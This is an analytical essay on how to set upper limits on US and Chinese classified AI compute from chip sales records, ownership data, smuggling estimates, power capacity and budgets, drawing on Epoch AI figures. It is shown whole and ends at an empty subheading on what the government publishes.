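# Upper limits on classified AI compute from chip sales, defense budgets and site power

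## What is being limited, and how an upper limit is built

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Governments do not publish how many of these chips run in their secret facilities, but they have to get the chips from a manufacturer, pay for them, power them and cool them, and each of those steps leaves records or physical traces. An analyst can use such a trace to calculate an upper limit on the number of chips in those facilities, which is valid if certain stated assumptions hold.

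The United States at the end of 2026 is a good example because American companies design most of the AI chips that analysts track, the government publishes at least the totals of its secret budgets, and the military spent the year bringing commercial AI onto secret networks. The Tech Portal's *US Defense Department signs contracts with Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS* (2026) describes one round of contracts for that work, which also included the startup Reflection AI. China is a useful contrast because part of its chip supply is smuggled. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, has to estimate the smuggled part by simulation, using indictments and press investigations.

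### What counts as classified AI compute

Classified AI compute means AI accelerators that run in secret government facilities or in the secret sections of commercial data centers, whoever owns them.

The government owns some of these accelerators outright, and outsiders mostly see the machines that are not secret. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Naval Postgraduate School had launched an Nvidia DGX GB300 system for weather modeling, cybersecurity, and oceanic and operations research. An agency that bought the same system for a secret building would presumably not announce it.

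Companies also own classified data centers. These sites, called classified cloud regions, have no connection to public networks and serve secret government work. Amazon says it opened the first such cloud in 2014, for Top Secret work, added a Secret region in 2017, and built a second region at each level between 2018 and 2025. It has since announced that it will invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. Smaller providers are entering too. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would run its cloud inside data centers accredited for intelligence work. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) describes an Amazon service for private firms with secret work,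 and the chips in that service also count as classified compute.

Scientific supercomputers are hard to classify. A laboratory may buy one to simulate weather or weapons, but if the machine contains accelerators, it can also train an AI model when no simulation is running. Amazon sells its new government capacity for both simulation and AI, so hardware no longer distinguishes a scientific system from an AI system. For an upper limit, the safe rule is to count every accelerator that does secret work, whatever its official purpose, including those in machines that alternate between open and secret work, and to exclude machines that do only open research.

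A data center's location on a military base is weak evidence that it does classified work. In November 2026 the US Army invited companies to build data centers on nine of its bases and depots, according to *Армия США объявила о плане создания центров обработки данных для искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Private investors would pay for the buildings, on leases that start at 25 years, and the Army has not promised to buy any of the computing. These would be ordinary commercial data centers on Army land. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts are also not all for classified work. They cover three groups of regions, one of which, GovCloud, handles sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

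### The unit: H100-equivalents

One AI chip can do several times the arithmetic of another, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's peak rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

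The rule relies on chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch calls the result an imperfect proxy. Two chips that do arithmetic equally fast can differ in how much memory they have, how fast they can read it, and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The speed of this exchange matters a great deal in training, because a large model is too much for one chip and developers spread the work over thousands. These chips have to pass updates to one another throughout the run, and they sit idle when the links between them are slow.

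A proposal in Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, shows how large the gap can get. They consider groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Such a group could still serve a finished model to users, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. A building full of these groups would have exactly the same H100e as a training cluster made from the same chips. So a limit in H100e is a limit on arithmetic, and the training that a government could do with that arithmetic may be a good deal less. (It may also be somewhat more, if the chips have better memory than the H100 and so waste less of their peak.)

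### Best estimates and upper limits

A best estimate is the analyst's central guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1,583,000 H100e for the compute that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1,008,000 to 2,549,000. On Epoch's model, the true figure is as likely to be above the median as below it. The top of the interval is more like an upper limit, but if the interval leaves equal chances on both sides, there is still about a one in twenty chance that the true figure is higher.

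An upper limit has to hold even if the government hiding the chips (the hider) bought cheaply, built efficiently and kept its secrets well. At each step of the calculation, the analyst therefore uses the plausible assumption that allows the hider the most chips. If even one step uses an average value instead, the result may be lower than the true number of chips, and so not an upper limit.

It is easy to mix a best estimate into an upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, derive a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster from Epoch's ownership data, which leave about 4.5 million chips outside the totals of the named companies. They reason that much of this remainder could likely be traced with more work, and arrive at a figure on the order of a million chips. That may well be the better guess, but the reduction is itself a best estimate, and a strict limit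 would include the untraced chips until someone had traced them.

Choosing a generous value at every step can put the limit well above the best estimate. The top of most of Epoch's intervals for chip sales is about 1.5 times the median. Raising three independent steps by that factor gives a limit about 3.4 times the best estimate, although all three are unlikely to err in the same direction at once. The limit also depends on a judgment about what is plausible, because without one the only safe limit on American secret compute would be every AI chip ever made. Analysts can reasonably disagree about that judgment, so a limit is of little use unless its assumptions are stated with it.

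Chips cost money to buy and draw electrical power to run, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. An analyst can start from spending, power or heat and work back to a number of chips.

| Trace | How to get from it to a number of chips | Assumption that favors the hider |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Divide the money for accelerators by the price of one | The largest believable share of the budget went to chips, at the lowest price |
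| Chips sold | Subtract the chips that records place elsewhere | Every chip without a named owner is in a secret facility |
| Watts | Take off cooling and other overhead, then divide by the power that each accelerator needs | The site uses its full supply, wastes little and runs the most efficient chips |
| Heat | Treat the heat removed as the electricity used, then continue as for watts | The cooling plant runs at full capacity |

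One site gives rough conversions between computing capacity, power and cost. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center it knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That comes to about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, which covers buildings, servers and cooling as well as the chips.

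Each link can fail in a different way. For instance, Konkel reports that Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, and computing paid for with credits may never appear at full price in a budget.

### When the smallest limit is the right one

If two limits cover the same chips, both must hold, so the smaller one governs. Amazon's government plan gives a simple example. At New Carlisle's ratios, $50 billion would pay for about 1 million H100e, while 1.3 gigawatts would run only about 830,000. Both figures describe the same planned data centers, and there is no use in paying for chips that have no power, so 830,000 is the figure to keep. (It is still an estimate. A true limit would assume newer chips, which do more arithmetic for each watt. And since construction starts only in 2026, most of this capacity is unlikely to be running by the end of the year.)

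Limits that cover different chips have to be added together. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that control them and warns that it tracks ownership, not use. An accelerator in Amazon's Top Secret region should therefore be counted in Amazon's total, along with the ones that serve ordinary customers. It would not be in the unattributed remainder, which is the chips recorded as sold but not assigned to a named owner. Amazon's secret regions could therefore be large even if the remainder is small.

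Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remainder limits government-owned machines to 1 million H100e and electricity limits company-owned secret regions to 400,000 H100e. The limit on classified AI compute is then the sum, 1.4 million H100e. Using only the smaller number would leave out the government's own machines.

Real holdings do not divide this neatly. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, so CoreWeave's chips inside an accredited government facility could be counted in either category, or in both. When in doubt, the analyst should let the categories overlap, because counting chips twice only loosens the limit, while leaving them out makes it wrong. The remainder can also be wrong. Until April 2026, a bookkeeping error inflated Epoch AI's figure for "Other" owners by around 1 million H100e.

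### Known sites, unknown sites, and who is looking

If a secret data center's location is known, outsiders may be able to see its substation and cooling equipment, which limit how much hardware can run inside. They cannot see how the electricity is divided between AI accelerators and storage, ordinary servers or other work. An upper limit therefore assumes that nearly all of it goes to accelerators, since that gives the highest estimate of the site's AI compute.

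When a site's location is unknown, there is no building to measure, so only chip sales and spending can give an upper limit. A search for buildings can at best rule out the larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100e, when nobody is trying to hide them. If the owner is hiding the site, they think facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. They also note that Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Most chips that nobody has matched to a building are presumably used for ordinary commercial work in uncataloged buildings, so failing to locate a chip is poor evidence that its use is secret.

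A limit on the largest single site does not limit the total, because compute can be spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could split a large training run among several data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites filled with H100s would hold 100,000 H100e, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

How far anyone can narrow these questions depends on what they have the right to see. An outside analyst works from public, commercial or leaked information, such as company accounts, budget totals, building permits and satellite images bought from a vendor. Agencies can shrink that supply at any time. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that, after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office in 2026, experts urged the office to share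 the kind of information its predecessor used to publish.

A treaty verifier, meaning an international body or a rival state with rights under an agreement, can demand records and access. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would draw on sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, with international inspectors checking samples. It would also use electricity data, which states may be more willing to share than other intelligence. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors enter data centers, count the chips and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem of accounting for how known data centers are used from the problem of confirming that nobody has hidden ones. An outside analyst faces the same two problems.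 Inspecting known sites helps a lot with the first but much less with finding undeclared data centers.

### What 100,000 H100e could train

A number of chips means more next to the work it could do. Developers measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Real runs reach only a fraction of the peak, and 40% is a reasonable figure. For 100,000 H100e over 100 days, at 86,400 seconds a day:

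100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run on the hypothetical secret cluster would reach roughly two thirds of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels that figure speculative.

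The newest models have probably used more compute, although their developers do not publish the numbers. A commenter in *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal online discussion, calculates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier run on 200,000 H100s over three months, and suggests around 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also informal, gives the same 1.3 × 10²⁷, "probably" for Mythos 5. The commenter's calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. On the same assumption, the 100,000 H100e would produce about 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and would need about 190 days to match the larger run. A government might accept the longer training time because it has no product to launch.

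A holding of 100,000 H100e is no longer large by commercial standards. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later.

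## Chip sales and ownership records

Subtracting the number of chips with known owners from the number sold gives an upper limit on secret holdings. Few companies make AI chips, and most of them are public and report their revenue. Epoch AI uses those reports to estimate both numbers. Its ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so a limit for the end of 2026 also requires an assumption about sales in 2026.

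### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity but does not regularly publish chip counts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch estimates them from the company's revenue. Epoch starts with Nvidia's revenue from data center "compute", which excludes networking equipment and was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by its price.

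In the three months to January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from Blackwell, the chip generation that followed the H100's, Hopper. You et al. put the price of the main Blackwell chip at the time at $33,000 to $42,000. At those prices, $11 billion would buy 262,000 to 333,000 chips (somewhat fewer if the sum included networking). Epoch AI treats 100,000 Blackwell chips as about 250,000 H100e, so the quarter's sales come to 650,000 to 830,000 H100e. Epoch's model repeats this kind of calculation many times, drawing prices and revenue shares at random from plausible ranges, and Epoch reports the median and the middle 90% of the results.

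Reported H100 prices vary from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip. For 2025, Epoch uses a range of $22,000 to $30,000, with a midpoint near $25,600. At $22,000, the price in that range most favorable to someone hiding chips, the chip count is 16% higher than at the midpoint.

Outsiders have had one good chance to check these estimates against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) You et al. had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Those estimates are close, but the Hopper one is not fully independent of Huang's figure. After You et al. fixed a bug that had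 made their model use prices that were too high, their Hopper count rose above Huang's number, and they raised their price assumptions slightly to bring it back down.

The Blackwell shortfall matters more for an upper limit because each Blackwell does so much arithmetic. If Huang's figure is right, Epoch's model was missing 460,000 of them, or about 1.15 million H100e, and the extra Hoppers offset only 300,000 H100e of that. The innocent explanations that You and colleagues offer include Nvidia selling more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell models than they assumed, but they did not resolve the difference.

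Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so an estimate cannot start from its own chip revenue. It can start from the AI revenue reported by Broadcom, the chip design company through which Google buys them. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Some 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. To estimate the price of each TPU, You and colleagues add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then add Broadcom's gross margin. If that margin is 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. By this method, Google pays about $4,100 for a TPUv6e and $12,000 for a TPUv7.

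The result is sensitive to which TPUs Google bought, and Epoch's evidence on that comes largely from conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch revised its estimates of the TPU mix and Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36% because more of them were newer models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, so a revision of that size amounts to about a million H100e.

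AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in selling accelerators to other companies, reports accelerator revenue together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. It disclosed that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch had to guess their share of AMD's data center revenue, with ranges as wide as 25% to 40% for one quarter.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimate and has said it trusts its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips least. It originally used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It judged that these were about half of all Trainium2s and so estimated a total of 2 to 3 million, or 1.3 to 2 million H100e at two thirds of an H100 each. A newer edition of its methodology relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, so the Amazon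 estimate may no longer be the weakest.

Most errors in the counts of Google and Amazon chips don't affect the estimate of chips without a known owner, because Epoch assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. If Epoch had undercounted TPUs by a million H100e, correcting the error would raise both the world total and Google's holdings by a million, and the unattributed remainder would stay the same. Errors in the Nvidia and AMD counts don't cancel this way, because those companies sell to many different buyers.

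In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100e across all makers, with Nvidia data through October 2025. The total for the end of 2025 is 20.2 million. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 account for most of the difference. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e that quarter, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, a total of 4.5 million.

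### The cross-check from memory and packaging

These revenue figures would not include accelerators that a maker sold off the books or that a company designed only for a government, but their makers would still need parts. Modern accelerators combine a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make HBM and that no company besides TSMC offers this kind of packaging at a comparable scale and yield.

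Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares the memory, packaging and silicon needed to make the chips in the sales data with the total supply of each. It calculates the amount needed by multiplying the number of chips by what each chip requires, with an allowance for faulty parts. Epoch AI estimates the total supply from TSMC's revenue, reports of packaging capacity and the memory makers' disclosures.

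Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, leaving less than 10% for everyone else. An unrecorded line of chips that needed the same parts in the same proportions could therefore have added at most about one ninth to the four companies' output, or just under 500,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. The actual limit was lower because Huawei and other known designers also used some of the remaining supply.

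The comparison also makes a large undercount of ordinary sales unlikely. If the four companies had sold a quarter more chips than Epoch estimates, they would have needed at least 112% of the parts that existed. But the check is only partly independent, because the demand side comes from Epoch's own sales data. A wrong assumption about how many parts fail in production could also hide a real gap. Logic chip production doesn't provide a useful limit, because the four companies used only about 12% of the most advanced output. A secret program could have obtained plenty of logic chips, but would have had trouble getting the memory and packaging.

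### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest technology companies. For most of 2025 it said that large cloud companies made up about half. Epoch AI divides the hyperscalers' portion among the companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then adjusts the shares to fit both Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending. For 2025 it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

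Large buyers also get a discount. If they pay 5% to 10% less than other customers and make up half the market, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the market average, and Epoch raises their counts accordingly. Meta's plans give some support to the shares. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch thinks Nvidia sold. The analysts' estimates implied 11%. Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

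Epoch uses data center capacity to estimate the holdings of two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave. Its figure for xAI comes from the company's two large sites in Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, and has since published its capacity in megawatts every quarter. Epoch uses those figures and the power needs of newer chips to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, or 852,000 including chips it had bought but not yet installed.

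Epoch's "Other" category covers chips that it cannot assign to a listed owner or to China. The largest part is probably held by "neoclouds", young companies like CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. The category also includes ordinary businesses that buy their own chips, such as Tesla, which alone reported 120,000 H100e. It also includes what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own.

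The remainder also includes US government purchases. Epoch AI lists the US national laboratories among the other owners and assigns every MI300A, an AMD chip for scientific computing, to this category. About 44,500 of those chips went into El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons simulations. A government machine in the remainder is not necessarily secret. The laboratory publicly acknowledges that it owns El Capitan, and only some of the work on it is classified.

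### The 4.5 million without a named company

Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch traced to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million. Of these, China has 1.12 million and other owners have 3.36 million.

The two authors call their unit "chips", but their numbers only add up if the unit is H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's H100e at the end of 2025. 71% of 20.2 million, plus the holdings of CoreWeave and xAI, is almost exactly the traced total.

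| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| *Traced to a named company* | *15.7* | *78%* |
| China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 | 17% |
| *Total* | *20.2* | |

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, about 25% of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million H100e. These figures measure computing power, not the number of physical chips. If all the chips in "Other" were Blackwells, its 3.36 million H100e would be only about 1.3 million physical chips.

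Koopmanschap and Barten do not show how they get from 4.5 million down to "on the order of a million", but Epoch's notes on who is in "Other" allow a rough check.

Subtracting China's 1.12 million, which belongs in the estimate for a different government, and Tesla's 120,000 leaves 3.24 million. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that comparison was about computing capacity, those 15 companies have at most 850,000 H100e between them. Sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, or about $30 billion. Excluding the part spent on networking, that would buy roughly 1.4 million H100e of the newest Blackwell chips.

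If none of the sovereign projects belong to those 15 neoclouds, about 1 million H100e are left over. If the neoclouds own all their chips through sovereign projects, subtracting both would count the same chips twice, and about 1.8 million are left. So "on the order of a million" is a reasonable guess. But the calculation only shows that known kinds of customers could plausibly have bought most of the remainder. A government contractor could look like any other mid-sized business buying servers, so a strict upper limit has to include the full 3.36 million.

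### Why the remainder is not yet an upper limit

Even the full 3.36 million may be too low, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. Each percentage point of the world total is about 200,000 H100e. If the hyperscalers held 66% instead of 71%, the remainder would grow by another million H100e, or 30%. An error of that size is possible because most Nvidia chips reach their final owner through a company that assembles servers, and Nvidia itself has to estimate how much of its revenue comes from customers it does not sell to directly.

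Epoch's total also omits chips sold before 2022 by Nvidia and before 2024 by most other makers, as well as chips from small designers and some of Nvidia's lesser data center chips. The missing older chips would add little because sales have grown so fast. Other simplifications make the total too high, which is harmless in an upper limit. Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired, and it counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

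The bigger difficulty is that ownership records do not show where chips are. Epoch AI does not track which country a chip is in, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch also counts rented chips as the property of the company that rents them out. Without a registry of chip locations, an analyst cannot tell whether a chip is in an ordinary Virginia data center or in a secret building next door.

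This is a serious problem for setting an upper limit on US classified compute, because the chips in classified cloud regions such as Amazon's count as traced. If the five hyperscalers devoted 1% of their chips to such regions, the regions would hold 143,000 H100e from those chips, and the ownership data would not change.

Epoch AI's recent work on who uses AI chips narrows the possibilities a little. Its median estimates for the five largest AI developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, most of it on chips that hyperscalers own. But that leaves many chips for advertising systems, cloud customers and other uses, and the intervals are too wide to identify a few hundred thousand chips in classified use by subtraction.

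### What smuggling shows about sales records

Chinese buyers have carried out the best-documented secret acquisition of AI chips. The United States restricted exports of its advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese companies wanted more and better chips than they could legally buy, and a black market met some of that demand.

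In an early estimate, Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on their work, gives their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000.

CNAS and Epoch estimated sales of banned chips in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Epoch, following CNAS, uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to around 118,000, close to the CNAS median.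 Most of the uncertainty is in the sales per seller. Some vendors told reporters they sold a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000.

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere outside the country, and somebody has to pass it on to a user inside. Epoch AI therefore made two separate estimates of the total through 2025, one from evidence of diversion and the other from evidence of resale.

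Its estimate of diverted chips comes from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. If these two cases had stayed secret, the public record would include only about 30,000 H100e.

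Epoch had to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its median estimate is that 25% of diverted compute has been detected, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that rate would imply about 1.1 million H100e of diverted compute. Epoch discounts the allegations because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Its median estimate is therefore about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The evidence does not favor either end.

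To estimate resale, Epoch extended the CNAS method to 2025 and allowed for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, when the *Financial Times* reported over $1 billion in black market sales in about three months. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could in principle find, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

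Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate alone because Epoch averages random draws from the two, and an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That makes sense for a best estimate if the errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent, but they may not be, because both depend on what the same few newspapers and prosecutors uncovered. 2.3 million is a safer upper limit on smuggling.

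Epoch's figure of 1.12 million H100e for China covers only legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, so it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch assumes that the smuggled chips did not come from the shares of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they must be part of the unattributed 3.36 million H100e under "Other". Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is a fifth of that amount, and the top of its interval is nearly half.

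Nvidia or its partners sold the smuggled chips, and the money went into the Nvidia revenue that Epoch starts from. The smugglers hid only the final owner. This suggests that the count of chips sold is fairly robust against secret buyers, but the list of owners can be off by hundreds of thousands of H100e for a year or more.

### When a state buys secretly but legally

Applying a 25% detection rate to American agencies would be a mistake. Smugglers get caught because they break the law, which gives prosecutors a reason to investigate and dealers a reason to inform on each other. Chinese dealers also had to post their stock on online marketplaces to find customers, so journalists could call them. An intelligence agency that buys servers through a cleared contractor commits no crime and needs no dealer, and no one is looking for it. The share of its purchases that becomes public could be far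 below 25%, or well above it if a law requires the agency to report them.

The seller's position also differs. One Chinese order worth $120 million was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, and the broker had to work around them. Nvidia staff inspecting a secret American facility would presumably hold security clearances and keep quiet about what they saw. Nvidia could also legitimately record the sale under the contractor's or server maker's name.

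A lawful buyer has little reason to keep a chip purchase out of the seller's accounts. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors whoever the customer is, so a government order would add to the total like any other. This makes total sales a better starting point for an upper limit than any list of known government machines.

### What domestic production adds in China's case

China can also make its own accelerators, but revenue figures are less useful for counting them. Huawei does not publish sales of its Ascend chips, so You and colleagues rely on other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips that China made without foreign parts. Until recently, Huawei got much of its silicon from TSMC and imported its memory.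 You and colleagues settled on about 800,000 chips for 2025 and 450,000 for 2024.

Most of Huawei's 2025 chips were the newer 910C, which has a rated speed slightly more than three quarters of an H100's. Huawei's output was equivalent to about 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90% interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). Together with about 400,000 H100e of legally purchased Nvidia chips, this accounts for nearly all of the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch assigns to China. Epoch has since started to track Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer.

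An upper limit for China can be simpler than the American one. Adding the tops of the intervals for Huawei's output and legal Nvidia purchases to 2.3 million smuggled H100e gives about 3.6 million H100e for the whole country at the end of 2025. China's secret work cannot use more than this, apart from Cambricon's chips, which are not counted, and any errors in the estimates. The limit applies regardless of which company owns a chip or which building it is in, but it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

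The figure for the end of 2026 will be higher. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C production in 2026. The United States has also approved exports of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, although deliveries had not begun by January.

The same approach gives almost no useful limit for the United States, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and the national total is many times larger than any secret program could be. An analyst has to subtract the chips held by known owners, so the result depends on how well Epoch has traced ownership.

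### The chip-based limit for the United States at the end of 2026

An analyst can put an upper limit on the government's own machines by taking the remainder outside China at the end of 2025 and adding the part of 2026 sales that will go to unnamed owners. One column of the table extends Epoch's medians, assuming sales stay at their late-2025 level, and the other uses the assumption at each step that allows the most hidden compute.

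| Step | Medians carried forward | Favoring the hider |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder outside China, end of 2025 | 3.4 million H100e | 5 million H100e |
| World sales in 2026 | 18 million H100e | 40 million H100e |
| Share going to unnamed owners outside China | 17% | 25% |
| Remainder outside China, end of 2026 | 6.4 million H100e | 15 million H100e |

Raising the remainder to 5 million, about 1.5 times the median, allows for the five-point error in the hyperscalers' share and for Blackwells that Epoch's model may have missed. The figure of 40 million for 2026 assumes that sales triple that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's shipments in H100e almost tripled in 2025. If every maker's sales had tripled each year, about two thirds of the 20.2 million, or 13.5 million, would date from 2025, and tripling that gives about 40 million. The 25% share allows for a trend Nvidia reported at the end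 of 2025, when its sales to other customers were growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

The upper limit from chip sales and ownership records is about 15 million H100e for AI compute that the US government itself owns and uses for classified work. This limit is very loose because it assumes, implausibly, that every neocloud outside the named ones, every sovereign project and every business in "Other" is a front for the US government. It also assumes that no large unrecorded line of accelerators exists. Memory and packaging figures for 2025 support that assumption but cannot prove it for 2026. Tracing more of the owners could lower the limit by millions of H100e.

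Classified cloud regions add to that compute, and chip records don't provide a useful upper limit on how much. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and will own far more by the end of 2026. Their commercial customers use most of those chips, but Epoch's ownership data doesn't show how many are left for classified work.

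## Defense and intelligence budgets

Spending can be used to set an upper limit on both the machines the government owns and the chips that agencies rent in classified cloud regions. Ownership records can't be used to limit the rented chips, but agencies still have to pay for them.

Agencies' spending on AI computing is hard to determine because the United States publishes the totals of its intelligence budgets but almost nothing about their contents.

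### What the government publishes

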